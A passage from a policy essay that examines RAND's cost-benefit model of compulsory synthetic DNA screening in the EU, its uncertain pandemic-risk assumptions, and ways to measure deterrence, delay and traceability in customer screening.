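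RAND adapted CLTR's model for the European Union, so the two studies are not independent. Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for compulsory screening and whose staff wrote the IFP essay, helped to fund RAND's work. The study considers four kinds of event: a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, a smaller global outbreak, serious damage to farming, and an incident that does not spread. For each one, RAND estimated:

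1. the yearly chance of the event and the damage it would do, including deaths and illness converted into money
2. the chance that it would start with synthetic DNA or RNA ordered in the EU
3. the share of such events that more screening would prevent
4. the cost of screening to governments, suppliers and researchers, including research that scientists would delay, abandon or move abroad

The calculation has more than 200 inputs, most of them uncertain. RAND therefore ran it 1,000 times, drawing a new value for each uncertain input every time, and averaged the results. The table gives yearly averages over ten years, compared with current practice.

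| Policy | Cost | Benefit | Net benefit | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €38 million | €180 million | €140 million | 1% |
| Condition of EU research funding | €140 million | €920 million | €780 million | 6% |
| Compulsory screening | €660 million | €4.1 billion | €3.5 billion | 35% |

RAND's summary gives the average net benefit of compulsory screening as €4.6 billion a year, but its detailed results show that this figure is for 2036 alone. Either way, the benefits come to about €6 for every €1 spent. Ninety percent of the model runs fell between a net loss of €400 million a year and a net gain of €14 billion a year.

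Most of that spread comes from RAND's assumption about how likely people are to cause a pandemic as harmful as COVID-19, by accident or on purpose. RAND puts the chance at 1 percent in 2027 and lets it grow with the DNA market. It based this on a survey in which experts put the yearly chance at 1.5 percent. RAND also assumes that such a pandemic would cost the EU between €12 trillion and €28 trillion. The estimated benefits are almost proportional to both the chance and the cost, so if the experts' figure is twice the true one, the true benefit is about half the estimate.

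RAND calculates that compulsory screening would stop paying for itself if the yearly chance of such an attack were below 0.06 percent. Its own results suggest a higher threshold, between 0.1 and 0.2 percent, because they put the benefits in 2036 at 5.6 times the costs. For the chance to be below either threshold, the experts would have to have overestimated it by a factor of five or more. That is possible, because there is no record of past attacks on this scale to check their estimates against.

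The assumptions about behaviour are also based on little evidence. Apart from European Commission officials, RAND interviewed only three suppliers, one university researcher and one screening specialist. It expects compulsory screening to reduce DNA orders in the EU by 0.6 percent, and calculates that the policy would fail if more than 11 percent of research stopped or moved abroad. That leaves a large margin for error. The expected reduction also seems plausible, because synthetic DNA usually accounts for less than 1 percent of a research budget.

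RAND expects about 65 percent of attacks to go ahead even under compulsory screening, mostly with DNA from foreign suppliers. About €1.8 billion of the €4.1 billion yearly benefit, or more than 40 percent, would come from preventing accidents, such as a laboratory ordering the wrong sequence or working with a pathogen it isn't equipped to handle.

These results are of little use to a drone company or errand marketplace, because the benefits come almost entirely from preventing pandemics. The invented company spent about £10,000 for each dangerous customer it found. That is well worth spending to stop someone from starting an epidemic, but perhaps not to stop a burglar from getting pictures of a house. If half of the refused customers then succeeded elsewhere, the checks would pay for themselves only if each dangerous customer would have caused more than £20,000 of harm on average.

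### Deterrence, delay and evidence

Besides blocking dangerous customers, screening may deter them, slow them down, or help investigators find them later. These effects are plausible, but unless someone measures them, a company could use them to excuse almost any screening failure.

Deterrence is the hardest to measure because a customer who never places an order leaves no record. Researchers have to compare harm with and without the check. That was feasible for LoJack, the hidden car transmitter, because car theft is common and some cities introduced the device before others. An errand marketplace could likewise introduce identity checks in a few cities first and compare complaints of fraud and harassment with those in other cities. It would also need figures from its competitors, since abusers may move elsewhere, as spammers did when China tightened its rules on domain names.

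Biological attacks are too rare for such a comparison. RAND instead assumes that attackers who know about screening can safely make only a limited number of attempts to get around it before they give up or get caught. This assumption is reasonable for a model, but it isn't evidence that real attackers would behave that way.

Delay is easier to test. Researchers can work out how many companies an invented customer must approach before one accepts the order, as they did for shell companies, and how many days this takes. If screening catches 90 percent of dangerous orders, a customer who chooses DNA makers at random would need an average of 1.4 attempts when 30 percent of them screen, 3.6 when 80 percent do, and 10 when all do.

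The extra attempts protect people only if someone notices them or uses the time they take. IFP wants DNA screening to allow time for better vaccines and protective equipment, which could take years to develop and distribute. A few more days of searching would help little with that, but might give a company that refused the customer enough time to alert the police.

An auditor could measure the evidence that screening produces by picking a sample of old orders, including some from resellers and AI agents, and asking the company who the end user of each one was. The useful results would be the share of orders the company could trace to a real person and how long it took. The number of reports to the authorities is a poor measure, because companies may report more just to protect themselves. The number of reports that investigators followed up would be a better measure, but companies can't find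 that out unless the authorities tell them.

Each of these measures needs a second figure for honest customers, such as how many gave up after a company questioned them. Monrad and colleagues include cheap and easy access for legitimate customers among their goals for 2030, but they don't set a number for it as they do for coverage and accuracy.

Better records could also give companies more reason to screen. According to IFP, DNA makers gain little from screening partly because it is hard to trace misused DNA to the company that made it. If investigators could trace it reliably, a careless supplier would have more to lose from filling a dangerous order.
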